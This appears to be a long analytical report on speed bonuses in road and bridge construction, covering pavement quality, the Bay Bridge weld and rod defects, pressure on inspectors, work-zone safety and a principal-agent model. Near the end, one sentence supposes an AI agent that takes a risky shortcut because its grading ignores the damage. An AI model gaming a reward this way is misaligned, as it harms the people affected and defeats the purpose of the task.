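Much of the other evidence on quality is opinion. Rister and Wang cite a survey of 39 states in which no agency thought time bonuses had harmed the quality of its projects, and the states concluded that any effect had been positive. But these agencies had chosen to use the bonuses, and they could judge quality only by the faults they had noticed.

For their national report, which covers effects on quality, Fick and colleagues consulted 12 contractors and promised them anonymity in the hope of unbiased answers. Anonymity makes it easier for a contractor to admit to cutting corners, but it doesn't help uncover faults the contractor never knew about, such as a poorly compacted patch that will break up years later.

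A Florida evaluation shows how unreliable such impressions can be. El-Gafy reports that the state's transportation department analyzed the cost and time of 16 completed projects with incentive/disincentive clauses and surveyed two contractors, three consultants and eight of its own engineers. The contractors thought the clauses had shortened the work, most of the consultants thought they had not, and the engineers were divided. Because people in the business disagreed even about speed, which anyone can check from project dates, their views on hidden quality deserve less weight.

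Easy deadlines may also explain why agencies see no harm to pavement quality. According to Rister and Wang, Florida cut its contract times by 20% without causing major delays, which suggests that contractors there had been able to finish early without rushing.

### Defects that take years to appear

When Rister and Wang wrote in 2004, almost none of the Kentucky roads built to the modern mix standard had reached their first major rehabilitation. They said it was too early to calculate how much poor material would shorten pavement life, and that they did not know how the low densities would affect performance. The tests could show that most of the asphalt met the state's standard at delivery, but not whether the weaker spots would fail early.

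To answer that, a researcher would have to go back to the places where samples scored badly and see how the road has worn, but the records often make this impossible. Baladi and Leveret studied whether Michigan's bonuses for material and ride quality, rather than speed, made pavements last longer. They requested the files of 77 projects and received 72. None of the files they searched contained the quality test results or showed where along the road the state had applied the bonuses and penalties. Only four projects without quality bonuses had enough data for comparison, and Baladi and Leveret drew no firm conclusion.

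Averages can also hide local faults. In 2003, before the repairs on I-94, the section's average index was about 15, but stretches of about a tenth of a mile ranged from about 5 to more than 30. If a crew rushes the last half-mile of a ten-mile job, the project's average will barely change, but the state may have to rebuild that half-mile years early.

Rare faults are even harder to detect in a small sample. Even if none of Michigan's 15 incentive projects had a severe hidden defect, the true rate of such defects could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in 20. A study of this size could detect whether bonuses regularly ruin roads within a few years, and the Michigan data show no sign of that, but it could not detect whether bonuses had raised the rate of severe defects from, say, 2% to 6%.

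Newer research has not settled the matter. *Impact of I/D Contracts Used for Expediting Michigan's Road Construction* (El-Gafy and Abdelhamid, 2015) also covers Michigan's program, so it is not independent confirmation. In 2019, Minnesota began studying whether construction incentives work and whether they lead local agencies to choose better contractors, which would have helped separate the effect of a bonus from the effect of who wins it. The Transportation Research Board's database entry for the project, *Construction Incentives*, lists its status as "Terminated".

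Work on linking construction tests to later wear is more promising. FHWA's *Quality Assurance Data Analysis as a Leading Indicator* (2022) used data from four states to examine whether construction test results could improve forecasts of pavement condition. An agency that linked the two could check whether low densities on projects with time bonuses lead to early cracking.

Michigan may struggle to repeat El-Gafy's comparison in the same form. Hasnat (2023), in *Development of an Enhanced Pavement Condition Score for Michigan*, explains that the distress index needs complicated and unusual data, and the state has had trouble finding companies to collect it. In August 2025, the state finished a review of the index and its methods for estimating pavement life.

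Pavement damage tends to reach the surface, where surveyors can count it. But a fault inside a bridge, like those engineers found in the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, may give no visible sign.

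## Hidden defects on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge

In 1989, an earthquake brought down part of the upper deck on the eastern half of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, and California eventually decided to build a new eastern span. It opened in 2013, ten years late and about $5 billion over budget. During construction, inspectors found cracks in the welds of the steel roadway, and 32 of the rods that help secure the bridge against earthquakes snapped.

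The most detailed account of how officials handled the cracks is the California Senate Transportation and Housing Committee's *The San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge* (2014), which the journalist Roland De Wolk wrote from interviews and project documents. The committee made no finding on the quality of the welds or the rods, and nobody De Wolk interviewed called the bridge unsafe. But most of the critics expected parts of it to need strengthening later, and many engineers thought the official estimate of a 150-year life was exaggerated. The case shows what happened to inspectors when their findings held up a late project, but it can't show how often speed harms bridges.

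### Cracked welds in Shanghai

In 2006, Caltrans hired American Bridge/Fluor, a joint venture, to build the suspension section of the bridge for about $1.4 billion. The joint venture hired ZPMC, a fabricator in Shanghai, to make the steel tower and roadway. Caltrans first sent an outside engineering firm, MACTEC, to audit the factory. Caltrans had required such audits since an earlier bridge job, when ZPMC and a subcontractor supplied 250,000 faulty bolts, partly because a Caltrans employee had accepted them "as is". MACTEC gave the factory a "contingent pass", finding that the factory had suitable facilities but lacked experience and qualified people. The bridge's managers went ahead, saying that ZPMC had dealt with these concerns.

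MACTEC's inspectors soon found cracks in the welds of the roadway deck. James Merrill, who led the team, told De Wolk that they saw hundreds of cracks with the naked eye. Douglas Coe, Caltrans's construction manager in Shanghai, said the count later reached thousands. The contract allowed no cracks, because passing trucks repeatedly flex a steel deck and can make a small crack grow. MACTEC rejected the panels, which threatened to delay the whole project.

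The heads of Caltrans and two other transportation agencies oversaw the project as the Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee. In March 2009, they recorded in their minutes that the situation called for "drastic measures". On May 19, they complained that problems were being found just before shipment, and approved $45 million to speed up the work. The Senate committee found that extra payments like this often went to contractors who were already missing deadlines, and tended to shorten the delays rather than put the work back on schedule.

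The contractor had reason to expect such payments, and a contractor that expects to be paid to make up delays has less reason to avoid them. Gary Purcell, the Caltrans engineer who dealt with the contractor directly, recalled a dinner in 2006 at which Steve Heminger, one of the overseers, announced in front of the contractor that he had $1 billion for contingencies. Heminger remembered saying that the amount was $900 million and that the overseers would spend some of it to save time under the right circumstances.

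Also in May 2009, Caltrans executives told the inspectors to report to the construction team, which was responsible for getting the steel finished. Until then, they had reported to the materials testing branch, which Caltrans kept separate from construction to help avoid conflicts of interest. Merrill said his supervisors had called him "too rigorous". Coe and Merrill said that Peter Siegenthaler, the principal construction manager, told Merrill to apply a less strict standard, an instruction Coe summed up as "don't find cracks".

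The committee's dates for this episode are not quite consistent. Its appendices show that Merrill left the project in 2008 and that the overseers awarded the inspection contract to another company, Caltrop, that December. According to the main account, Caltrans gave Merrill and MACTEC the new instructions in May 2009. MACTEC's and Caltrop's work may have overlapped, but the order of events is less certain than the main account suggests.

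Coe insisted that if Caltrans was going to accept cracks the contract prohibited, it should at least put that in writing. Caltrans eventually issued a change order, a formal amendment to the contract, that let some of the cracks stand. In August 2010, the overseers approved another change order, related to the late steel. At $185 million, it was the most expensive change order of the project. Heminger put the final cost of the weld dispute at $100 million.

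### The managers' replies

Heminger, Siegenthaler and two other managers told De Wolk that the cracks were repairable, that most had been fixed, and that the bridge was safe. Heminger argued that all steel decks have cracks and that a contract demanding perfect welds would never end, because inspectors with better equipment would keep finding smaller flaws. "The issue was not whether there's a crack there, it's whether it matters," he told a Senate hearing. Engineers had to judge whether a crack was likely to grow, and he said they had done so openly, with independent review.

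Siegenthaler and Tony Anziano, Caltrans's program manager, described the new reporting line as "streamlining" for a factory across the Pacific. Siegenthaler said MACTEC had failed to provide inspections when needed, and blamed much of the delay on inspectors who refused to stay late to approve repairs. Heminger said that if Merrill's firm had stayed, "we would still be in a dead stop over there".

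MACTEC lost its contract, and the company that later bought it said this felt like retribution. Anziano said that MACTEC had refused to let Caltrans audit its records, which the company denied. He also produced documents showing that Caltrans had tried to extend the contract in March 2008, but that was before the weld dispute escalated.

At least nine people who had worked on the bridge told De Wolk that managers had silenced them or moved them aside. Anziano disputed their accounts individually. He said that one had volunteered for a desk job, that another's employer had removed him for abusive behavior, and that Coe could not work with the contractors. His deputy, Kenneth Terpstra, said he could name 800 other people who would give a different account. De Wolk could not settle most of these disagreements, and both sides had reputations to protect.

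The managers' best evidence on the welds themselves is outside experts' approval. John Fisher of Lehigh University, a noted authority, concluded that the cracks would not grow. Alan Cavendish-Tribe, a welding consultant, found that the finished work met the contract and the welding code. Keith Devonport, an engineer who had shown Cavendish-Tribe around the factory, accused him of ignoring problems. Cavendish-Tribe replied that crews had done extra work on those problems and inspectors had checked it. He also credited a new system of inspecting each stage of fabrication, which Devonport had left too early to see working.

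However, Fisher relied on data from the bridge's managers, and inspectors disagreed about how thorough the weld inspections had been. Devonport and John Kinsey, a specialist in weld testing, had wanted an ultrasonic scan with the probe held at 45 degrees to the weld. Devonport said early trials of the scan had revealed a big problem. Kinsey said inspectors used it on only some of the roadway sections. Heminger replied that the contract didn't require the scan, while the critics said the contract required compliance with a welding code that did. Anziano said the design firm had decided against using the scan. Fisher could not have taken into account any cracks that only this scan would have found.

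The Senate committee recommended that an independent party test the welds again, with credible critics present. Claims Journal (2014) reported that, at a hearing on the findings, officials promised to address the problems but said the bridge was safe. The committee's chairman, Mark DeSaulnier, told them they were "in denial" about Caltrans's culture.

### The anchor rods

The snapped rods were a separate problem from the Shanghai welds. At one pier, steel assemblies called shear keys transfer earthquake forces from the roadway into the pier, and long steel rods clamp them to the concrete. According to the Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee's *Report on the A354 Grade BD High-Strength Steel Rods* (2013), a company in Ohio made 96 rods for two of these keys between June and September 2008. Each was three inches thick and 10 to 17 feet long. American Bridge/Fluor installed them that October,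 and crews then poured concrete around them, which put their lower ends out of reach.

Crews tightened the rods in early March 2013. By March 14, 32 had broken, and Caltrans loosened the rest to prevent further failures. Metallurgists blamed hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen inside hard steel makes it brittle, so it can crack days after a crew puts it under tension.

The two committees disagree about whether haste in 2008 kept inspectors from finding the defect. The Senate committee cites MACTEC's records, which show that the rods arrived "too late to allow normal release procedures", only days before installation. The committee concluded that Caltrans accepted them "as is", without the usual testing, and so did not know they were inadequate. Merrill said he had asked for more tests and was "basically told to stop bringing it up". He said Anziano had told him this, but Anziano denied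 it.

The oversight committee agrees that the contractor shipped the rods before laboratory testing was complete, to keep the pier on schedule. But it reports that nobody installed them until they had passed every required test, and found no evidence that the early shipment led to the failures. The claim that they passed every test is overstated. The standard required the steel to stretch by at least 14% before breaking, and some samples from two of the seven batches fell short, with the lowest at 12.5%. Caltrans accepted them as "fit-for-purpose" on October 16, 2008. The director of Caltrans also sat on the oversight committee, so it was partly judging its own members' work.

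Even so, the oversight committee makes a good case that the usual tests would have missed the defect. The rods met the basic requirements of the industry standard. Inspectors measured hardness halfway between the center and the surface, as the standard specified, and got acceptable results, but the dangerously hard steel was near the surface. The contract also called for a hydrogen embrittlement test, but technicians ran it only on rods up to an inch and a half thick, and the rods that broke were three inches thick.

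Much of the trouble began with the design. Caltrans and the design firm knew that dipping such strong steel in molten zinc to prevent rust could make it brittle. They took reassurance from another bridge, where similar rods had shown no apparent problems. But those rods were only snug-tight, while the Bay Bridge rods had to hold about 70% of the load they were designed to withstand. The oversight committee blamed Caltrans, the designers and the contractor.

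Caltrans may still have missed a chance to find the fault because of schedule pressure. In October 2008, it ordered an additional magnetic test for surface cracks on highly stressed rods, but the 2008 batch already had its zinc coating, so it was too late to test those rods. With more time between fabrication and installation, someone might also have followed up on the poor stretch results.

Rushing to finish the pier gained little, because the roadway above it was not in place until three years later. The rods stood in open ducts for more than four years before crews tightened them. Rainwater collected in the ducts, and Caltrans repeatedly had to have it pumped out. The oversight committee thinks the water may have added to the hydrogen in the steel. If so, both the rush to finish the pier and the later delays elsewhere on the bridge harmed the rods.

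### How a deadline reaches the inspectors

Lewis and Bajari's explanation of how Minnesota maintained quality depends partly on oversight by the state's project engineers. On the Bay Bridge, the people overseeing the work answered to Caltrans, which was also desperate to finish. According to a Sacramento Bee investigation summarized by Claims Journal, Caltrans paid the Shanghai fabricator millions of dollars to work faster while spending hundreds of millions to fix problems with its work. Brian Maroney, the bridge's chief engineer, called the fabricator's results excellent.

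Under those conditions, each panel an inspector rejects creates a problem for the inspector's own client. The crew has to repair the weld, the inspector has to check it again, and the ship may leave late. A manager responsible for the opening date can avoid this by deciding that some cracks don't matter, choosing a test that finds fewer of them, or replacing a slow inspection firm. Each decision may have a sound engineering or administrative reason, and the manager may sincerely believe it. But the decisions all favor the schedule, so together they can let through more defects than anyone intended.

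Inspectors also notice what happens to colleagues who cause delays. Purcell said people who got in the way of the schedule were asking for trouble. Kinsey said he was moved from weld testing to jobs such as finding apartments for engineers, and at times he believed that "schedule was trumping quality". An inspector who sees this may stop asking for further tests even if no manager orders it. The records would then show fewer cracks, just as they would if the welding had improved.

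The Bay Bridge case weakens some of the reassuring evidence from ordinary road contracts. The deductions that Bajari and Lewis compared in California depended on what Caltrans staff found and chose to penalize. If a time incentive makes both the contractor and the state's engineers less careful, defects could rise while deductions stay the same. Kentucky's density measurements are less exposed to this problem because a laboratory measures cores from the road, although someone still chooses where to take the cores.

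Heminger's objection to endless inspection is still serious. Inspectors can be too strict when delay doesn't harm them, and on this project delay was dangerous because more than 280,000 vehicles a day were using a bridge whose old eastern span might not survive another large earthquake. An owner could reasonably accept some imperfect welds to get drivers off the old span sooner. But to make that trade well, the owner needs to know how many cracks there are and how bad they are, and pressure on inspectors makes that information less reliable.

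### The $20 million bonus

In 2010, two years after the rods were made, the overseers agreed to a bonus for opening the bridge, so the bonus can't have caused the rods' defect. The Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee's *2010 Third Quarter Project Progress and Financial Update* (2010) records that they changed the contract that September to speed up the remaining work and open the bridge by 2013. The plan allowed traffic onto the new span before crews finished nonessential items such as architectural lighting. Marketplace's *Deadline incentive speeds up Bay Bridge project* quotes a bridge spokesman, Randy Rentschler, who said the aim was to replace the vulnerable old span as soon as possible.

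The contractor would get a $20 million bonus if the bridge opened by Labor Day weekend in 2013, and would pay $100,000 for each day it opened after the end of November, up to $125 million. After the rods broke, 14 state legislators demanded assurance that the bonus was not determining the opening date, according to SFist's *Bay Bridge Builder Gets 20 Million* (2013). A spokesman replied that the bridge would open "when it is safe and not a day before".

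On July 8, the overseers postponed the opening until about December 10, as ENR's *Bay Bridge Opening Delayed and Failed Bolt Findings Released* reported. Under the contract, the delay would have cost the contractor the $20 million bonus and about $1 million in late charges unless the overseers excused it. Five weeks later, they reversed the decision. Crews could not replace the rods, so they were building a steel saddle over each shear key to do the rods' job. Engineers had proposed a temporary fix until the saddles were ready.

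This time, the overseers sought outside opinions before going ahead. According to the Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee's *2013 Fourth Quarter Project Progress and Financial Update* (2014), the project's earthquake review panel supported the temporary fix, and FHWA and engineers from two other firms agreed that it would protect the bridge. The span opened on Labor Day, and crews finished the saddles on December 18. The bonus gave the contractor a reason to want the earlier date, but the overseers decided. They had a strong safety reason to move drivers off the old bridge.

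It is unclear whether the contractor received the full $20 million. SFist's *Bay Bridge Gets Its Temporary Shims* (2013) reported in August that the contractor was getting the money and had already received $16 million the year before for meeting earlier milestones. But DeSaulnier said officials had assured him that Caltrans would consider the broken rods when deciding how much to pay, according to KQED's *Bay Bridge Critic Not Worried About Bonus Payments*. After the bridge opened, Fluor (2013) announced that the joint venture had met the requirements for opening it, but did not confirm that Caltrans had paid the bonus.

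### Who paid for the defects

In September 2015, the overseers withheld $15.2 million from American Bridge/Fluor. KQED's *Caltrans Seeks Penalties Against Bay Bridge Contractor, Designer* breaks this down into $8 million toward the $24 million cost of dealing with the broken rods, $3 million for faulty grout around another set of rods, and $4.2 million for delays. The overseers also sought $8 million from the designers and left Caltrans to cover the remaining third of the rod costs. At the same meeting, they approved up to $4.2 million in extra pay to the contractor for the early opening and formally accepted the bridge as complete.

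The contractor filed a claim for $49.2 million, covering unpaid work and the cancellation of its penalty for the broken rods, which was by then $8.5 million. It argued that Caltrans had chosen that type of rod despite expert warnings and had never passed the warnings on. Courthouse News' *$34M Settlement Reached for Defective Work on Bay Bridge* reports that the overseers settled in 2018, paying the contractor $25.5 million and dropping the penalty. Heminger disputed that they had waived the penalty, saying the contractor had in effect paid it by accepting about $25 million less than it had asked for.

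Ellison reports in *Bay Bridge Builder Escapes $8M Fine in Deal to Settle Bolt Debacle* that, at the time of the settlement, the designers had not paid their share and Caltrans had refused to pay its own. Ellison put the full cost of the rod failure at close to $50 million. Caltrans had helped choose the rods and had accepted them in 2008, so it was in a weak position to make the contractor pay for them.

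### The bridge since it opened

A year after the opening, Caltrans found another problem at the base of the bridge's tower, where 424 rods help steady it in an earthquake. Bad grout had let water into the shafts, and about a quarter of the rods had been soaking in bay water. Maroney told the overseers that the grout "was put in wrong, it was inspected wrong", according to KTVU's *$15M withheld from Bay Bridge contractor for faulty anchor rods*. The contractor said it had followed the specifications and blamed Caltrans's construction decisions for the leaks.

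Caltrans pulled on the rods for several weeks, and 99% remained intact. It removed four for closer study and found microscopic cracks in three. Some experts suspected hydrogen embrittlement again, but Maroney said there was no solid evidence of it. In computer simulations of a major earthquake, the tower performed almost as well without the rods, so Caltrans left the others in place. Workers finished replacing the grout in 2017, at a cost of $8.5 million, and installed corrosion sensors in 18 of the 424 shafts.

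In 2018, Courthouse News listed the bridge's known defects, including leaking bolt holes and cracks in the foundation, but did not mention growing cracks in the deck welds. Maroney had also told the overseers that steel in parts of the tower was weaker than expected, but not weak enough to endanger the bridge in an earthquake. Traffic stresses the deck welds every day, so growing cracks should eventually become visible to inspectors, but only a major earthquake would fully test the shear keys and tower rods.

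If cracks appear, engineers will want to know whether they grew from flaws seen in Shanghai. American Bridge/Fluor had started a database to track all 918,359 welds, and Caltrans had spent $13 million on it by 2014. When the Senate committee asked for a copy, Anziano first said it was still a draft. Caltrans officials later said the data belonged to the contractor until the state accepted the finished database.

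## Safety of workers and drivers on accelerated projects

In 2019, the recordable injury rate in highway construction and maintenance was 21% higher than in general construction, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Practices to Motivate Safe Behaviors with Highway Construction and Maintenance Crews*. A faster job means fewer days on which drivers merge through traffic cones and crews work beside moving cars. But contractors often save days by working at night, lengthening shifts or putting more people and machines into the same closed lane, and any of these could raise the risk per hour of work. Researchers have measured how crashes vary with a work zone's duration much better than how hurrying affects the safety of the people in it.

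### Fewer days of roadworks

Schattler, Maharjan and colleagues (2020), in *Work Zone Safety Performance on Illinois State Routes*, fitted a crash model to 384 work zones. With length, traffic and speed limits held constant, the expected number of crashes is proportional to

$$D^{0.904},$$

where $D$ is how long the work zone lasts. If a zone lasts 30% less time, the model predicts 28% fewer crashes. For crashes that injure or kill someone, the exponent is 0.812 and the predicted reduction is 25%.

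Studies elsewhere give similar figures. The Highway Safety Manual, a standard American reference for predicting crashes, uses data from 36 California freeway work zones, where each 1% increase in duration was associated with 1.11% more crashes. A later study of 162 Midwestern work zones found 1.01% more. The University of Missouri's *Development and Application of Work Zone Crash Modification Factors* reports both figures and suggests that such figures could help an agency decide whether to pay a contractor to finish early.

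The models probably overstate the benefit for that purpose. They compare different jobs, and a job that lasts longer usually involves more work, while a contractor chasing a bonus has to do the same work in fewer days. Also, many crashes in a work zone would have happened on that road anyway, so finishing a month early prevents only the extra crashes that the work zone would have caused. In a study of Virginia crash records that the University of Missouri summarizes, Clark and Fontaine (2015) could link only 23% of the crashes recorded near work zones directly to the roadworks.

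Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), whose work University of Missouri also describes, estimated those extra crashes on 64 freeway projects. They predicted how many crashes each road would have had without the work, using its own history and the records of similar roads, and compared the prediction with what happened. On these projects, crashes exceeded the prediction by the following amounts:

| Condition of the site | By day | By night |
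|---|---|---|
| Crew working, lane closed | 66% | 61% |
| Crew working, all lanes open | 31% | 58% |
| Nobody working, all lanes open | 13% | 24% |

An idle hour adds far fewer crashes than an hour of work with a lane closed. A contractor that does the same work in fewer days to earn a bonus mostly removes idle hours.

### Night work

Agencies often keep lanes open for daytime traffic, so more of the work happens at night. Colorado, for example, has combined cash incentives with limits on when contractors can disrupt traffic. Closing a lane raises each driver's crash risk by about the same proportion at night as during the day, but far fewer drivers pass through at night. Work that needs a closed lane therefore causes fewer extra crashes in total when done at night. On a California freeway carrying 250,000 vehicles a day, moving 100 hours of such work from day to night would save an estimated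 $40,000 or more in crash costs for each mile of work zone.

That advantage largely disappears when the crew works beside the road and leaves every lane open. Glare from work lights, trucks pulling in and out of the site, and drowsy or drunk drivers may contribute to the higher night figure in the table, but the data can't separate their effects. The estimate is fairly uncertain because crews seldom worked at night without closing a lane.

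Night work is less clearly safe for the crew. New York keeps unusually detailed records of both traffic crashes and worker accidents on its projects. Crashes involving workers, construction vehicles or debris made up a larger share of work-zone crashes at night than by day. So did crashes in which a vehicle entered the closed area and workers were involved. Worker accidents were no more severe at night, but the records could not show whether they were more frequent. Moving work to the night may make the road safer for drivers but more dangerous for the crew.

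### Long shifts and tired crews

Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, searched about 10,000 studies from all industries and found 22 that met their criteria. People who worked more than 12 hours a day had 24% more accidents, near-accidents and injuries than people who worked eight hours or less, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 40%. Working more than 55 hours a week was also associated with a 24% increase, but the confidence interval ranged from a 2% reduction to a 57% increase. Incidents did not clearly increase with shifts of more than eight hours in general, overtime, or weeks of 41 to 54 hours.

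Matre and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low. The 24% figure for long days comes from three studies. Only one of the 22 studies looked specifically at construction workers, and Matre and colleagues judged its risk of bias to be high. Estimates for overtime also vary widely. *Identifying Work-Related Injuries Among Healthcare Workers in Makkah Hospitals, Saudi Arabia* cites a study that found a 61% higher injury rate in jobs with overtime, while Matre and colleagues report an 8% increase that was not statistically significant.

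The timing of shifts may affect workers' risk of injury as much as their length does. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compared the days on which Finnish hospital employees got hurt with other days in the same employees' schedules. The odds of injury were about normal on a night shift but 33% higher on the shift after a night shift. They were 23% higher on shifts of 12 hours or more. Hospital work is very different from road work, but these results suggest that road crews could be at particular risk when they switch from nights back to days.

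In 2011, researchers surveyed 47 workers and managers about sleep and fatigue on three accelerated highway projects in Florida, New York and Washington. The nine who had just worked during a 55-hour weekend closure had averaged 73 hours of work in the previous week, compared with 47 hours for the others. Based on how long each person had slept and been awake, the researchers classed 67% of the nine as at risk of a fatigue-related error, compared with 11% of the others. Two people on different projects recalled mistaking an open traffic lane for a closed one at night while struggling with fatigue.

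According to the log from one weekend closure, a manager started office work at six on Friday morning, went back to the site that night, and first slept at eight on Saturday morning, about 26 hours later. *The importance of extended working hours for work-related injuries* (Garde, 2021) reports that being awake for 18 hours impairs performance about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The survey covered nine people, too few to estimate an injury rate, and mainly measured tiredness, but it shows that a closure of this kind leaves people working beside traffic with too little sleep.

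### How much extra risk cancels out the time saved?

If an accelerated schedule cuts the hours people spend in a work zone by a fraction $s$, the total number of injuries stays the same when the risk per hour rises by

$$\frac{1}{1-s} - 1.$$

For a 30% cut, $s$ is 0.3 and the break-even rise is about 43%. Suppose a crew of 50 needs 100 eight-hour days for a job, or 40,000 hours of labor. At one injury per 10,000 hours, the crew would suffer four injuries on average. If the contractor finishes in 70 days and total hours also fall by 30%, to 28,000, the average would drop to 2.8 at the same injury rate. The rate would have to rise by about 43% to bring the average back to four.

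Hours in the zone can fall like this if, for example, the contractor has a factory make large bridge parts. But many jobs need about the same labor at any speed. The 50 workers would then work the same 40,000 hours over 70 days, or about 11.4 hours a day each. Their total exposure would stay the same, so any rise in hourly risk would add injuries.

The evidence on long shifts doesn't establish whether hourly risk would rise. If the 24% increase for very long days is a rise in risk per hour, the compressed job causes about five injuries instead of four. But the Finnish study measures risk per shift, and a worker has 50% more time to get hurt in a 12-hour shift than in an eight-hour one. If the 24% is also a rise per shift, each worker does 70 somewhat riskier shifts instead of 100 ordinary ones, and the total falls to about 3.5 injuries. A contractor could avoid long shifts by hiring a second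 crew, but then more people and machines might have to share the same space. None of these studies measured the effect of crowding.

Finishing sooner usually benefits drivers, but by less than the number of days saved suggests. Suppose this job closes a lane only while the crew is working, for 800 hours in total whether it takes 100 days or 70, and the road normally has one crash every 100 hours. For simplicity, assume that traffic is the same at all hours, and that crashes run 60% above normal during work and 15% above normal the rest of the time. Over 100 days, the work zone causes 7.2 extra crashes, 4.8 of them during work. Over 70 days, it causes 6.1, with the same 4.8 during work but only 1.3 at other times. Shortening the job by 30% therefore prevents only 15% of the extra crashes. Even that gain would disappear if hasty work raised crashes during working hours from 60% above normal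 to about 74%.

### Projects with and without bonuses

Pyeon and Kim (2017), in *Transportation Construction Work-Zone Safety Impact on Time-Related Incentive Contracting Projects*, wrote that contractors and state agencies believed accelerated work was safer for drivers, but that nobody had tested this statistically. To test it, they mapped police crash records from 2002 to 2011 onto the sites of 19 California projects with time incentives and 13 without. On the projects with incentives, crashes averaged 4.3 before construction, 5.6 during it and 4.2 afterward. On the projects without incentives, the averages were 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. Neither set of differences was statistically significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.985), and Pyeon and Kim concluded that there was "no adverse safety impact".

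The data are too weak to show that the incentive projects did not raise crashes. Crashes rose by about 30% during construction on the incentive projects and by 9% on the others, but Pyeon and Kim never tested the two groups against each other. They also treated the before, during and after figures as if they came from different sites, so the large differences between sites hid any change over time. With that much variation, the test could detect a rise on the incentive projects only if crashes more than doubled during construction, so it would probably have missed a 60% increase.

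The projects also varied widely. Those with incentives ranged from a $181,900 road-surfacing job to a $215 million earthquake retrofit, and one installed an underwater electrical cable. Construction took from 20 to 1,130 days, and Pyeon and Kim do not explain how they made crash counts comparable over such different periods. They also did not adjust for traffic or check whether the incentives had sped up the work. They acknowledge that the sample was small, at about 10% of California's incentive projects, and recommend at least 30 projects of each type.

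Crash totals alone can mislead, because a faster method could cause fewer crashes and still hurt more people. The University of Missouri reports that See and colleagues (2009) studied the "Iowa weave", a traffic layout designed mainly to speed up construction. The crash rate was about 30% lower than with a conventional lane closure. The published adjustment factors imply 46% fewer crashes overall, but more than twice as many that injured or killed someone. The differences in the number and severity of crashes were not statistically significant, so they don't prove that the layout was dangerous.

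Pyeon and Kim did not count injuries to crews, and no study appears to have compared worker injury rates on bonus contracts with those on similar ordinary contracts. Such a study would need to count hours worked as well as injuries, since an accelerated job might have more injuries per day simply because more people were on site.

### Crashes and injuries in the bonus formula

Whether a bonus reflects crashes depends on who calculates it. The road user cost in the FHWA manual includes crashes, but practitioners can choose which impacts to count, and it has no separate item for injuries to the crew. The federal advisory on bonuses also tells states to consider traffic safety, but Gillespie (1998) reports in *Estimating User Costs as a Basis for Incentive/Disincentive Amounts* that Colorado knowingly left accident costs out of a lane rental fee. Gillespie suggests that the cost of delay, usually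 the largest and easiest to calculate, was sometimes enough on its own to justify a sum that would motivate the contractor.

Some newer methods define road user cost without crashes. The formula in *Calculating the True Costs of Pavement Maintenance and Roadway Reconstruction Projects* adds up lost time, vehicle operating costs and emissions, and leaves crash costs for a separate calculation. Fisher (2018) also calculates crash costs separately, using work-zone records from eight states. An engineer who bases a bonus only on this "road user cost" will leave crashes out. Agencies that include crashes must estimate the cost of each one, and Gillespie found that the estimates states used differed by up to a factor of four.

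If a shorter job prevents crashes, a bonus that leaves out crash costs is too small. Including those costs corrects the value of a saved day, but it doesn't charge the contractor for saving that day dangerously. Suppose an agency pays $30,000 for each day saved, based on reduced delay, and extra crashes cost the public $2,000 a day at the normal pace. A contractor that finishes in 70 days instead of 100 earns $900,000. If its hurried lane closures double the daily crash cost, the total crash cost rises from $200,000 to $280,000, but the bonus stays the same. If the agency had added the normal crash cost to the daily rate, it would have paid another $60,000 for improved safety even though crash costs rose.

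The faster schedule might still be worthwhile, since it would save drivers $900,000 in delay and cost them $80,000 in extra crashes. But the bonus gives the contractor no reason to look for a safer way to save the same 30 days. Similarly, a length penalty gives an AI agent no reason to avoid a risky shortcut if the grading doesn't count the damage.

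## When a speed bonus makes skipping a check worthwhile

A contractor can save two days by ordering steel earlier or by leaving out a weld test, and a daily bonus pays the same for both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. One of its opening examples is the debate over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, writing and other things the tests don't measure.

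### How pay for speed can reduce care

In the model, an owner hires a contractor who divides effort between speed and care. The owner can measure speed, though imperfectly, but cannot measure care at all. Pay therefore consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus at the rate $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured speed. The rate that creates the most value for the two parties together is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-\dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

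$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the owner's gains from one more unit of effort on speed and on care. $C_{11}$ is how quickly the contractor's cost of an extra unit of effort on speed rises as the contractor puts more effort into speed, and $C_{22}$ is the same for care. $C_{12}$ is how much more an extra unit of effort on care costs when the contractor works harder on speed. $r$ is the contractor's aversion to risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the error in measuring speed.

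The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of care the contractor gives up for each unit of effort added to speed. Suppose an extra hour of effort on speed is worth $1,000 to the owner, an extra hour of care is worth $1,500, and each hour added to speed takes half an hour from care. The lost care is worth $750, so the top of the fraction is $1,000 minus $750, or $250. Even if the owner can measure speed perfectly, the best bonus is a quarter of what the speed is worth. If each added hour takes 48 minutes from care, the lost care is worth $1,200 and the formula gives a negative rate. Since a contractor can usually slow down without effort, the owner then does best to pay no bonus.

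If $C_{12}$ is zero, the contractor can work faster without taking less care, and the second term disappears. If $C_{12}$ is negative, effort on speed makes care easier, and the owner should pay a larger bonus than speed alone would justify.

The denominator lowers the bonus when luck strongly affects the finishing date, because the contractor bears that risk. This seems to matter little on small road jobs. In Lewis and Bajari's lane rental simulation, payments to the contractor had a standard deviation of only $12,000, on contracts averaging $1.2 million. Competition between speed and care is therefore a more important reason to limit the bonus.

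Home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with an extreme case in which the contractor can switch attention freely between speed and detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. On a fixed fee, the contractor still does a reasonable amount of work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. But any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to neglect detail entirely, so the best contract has no bonus.

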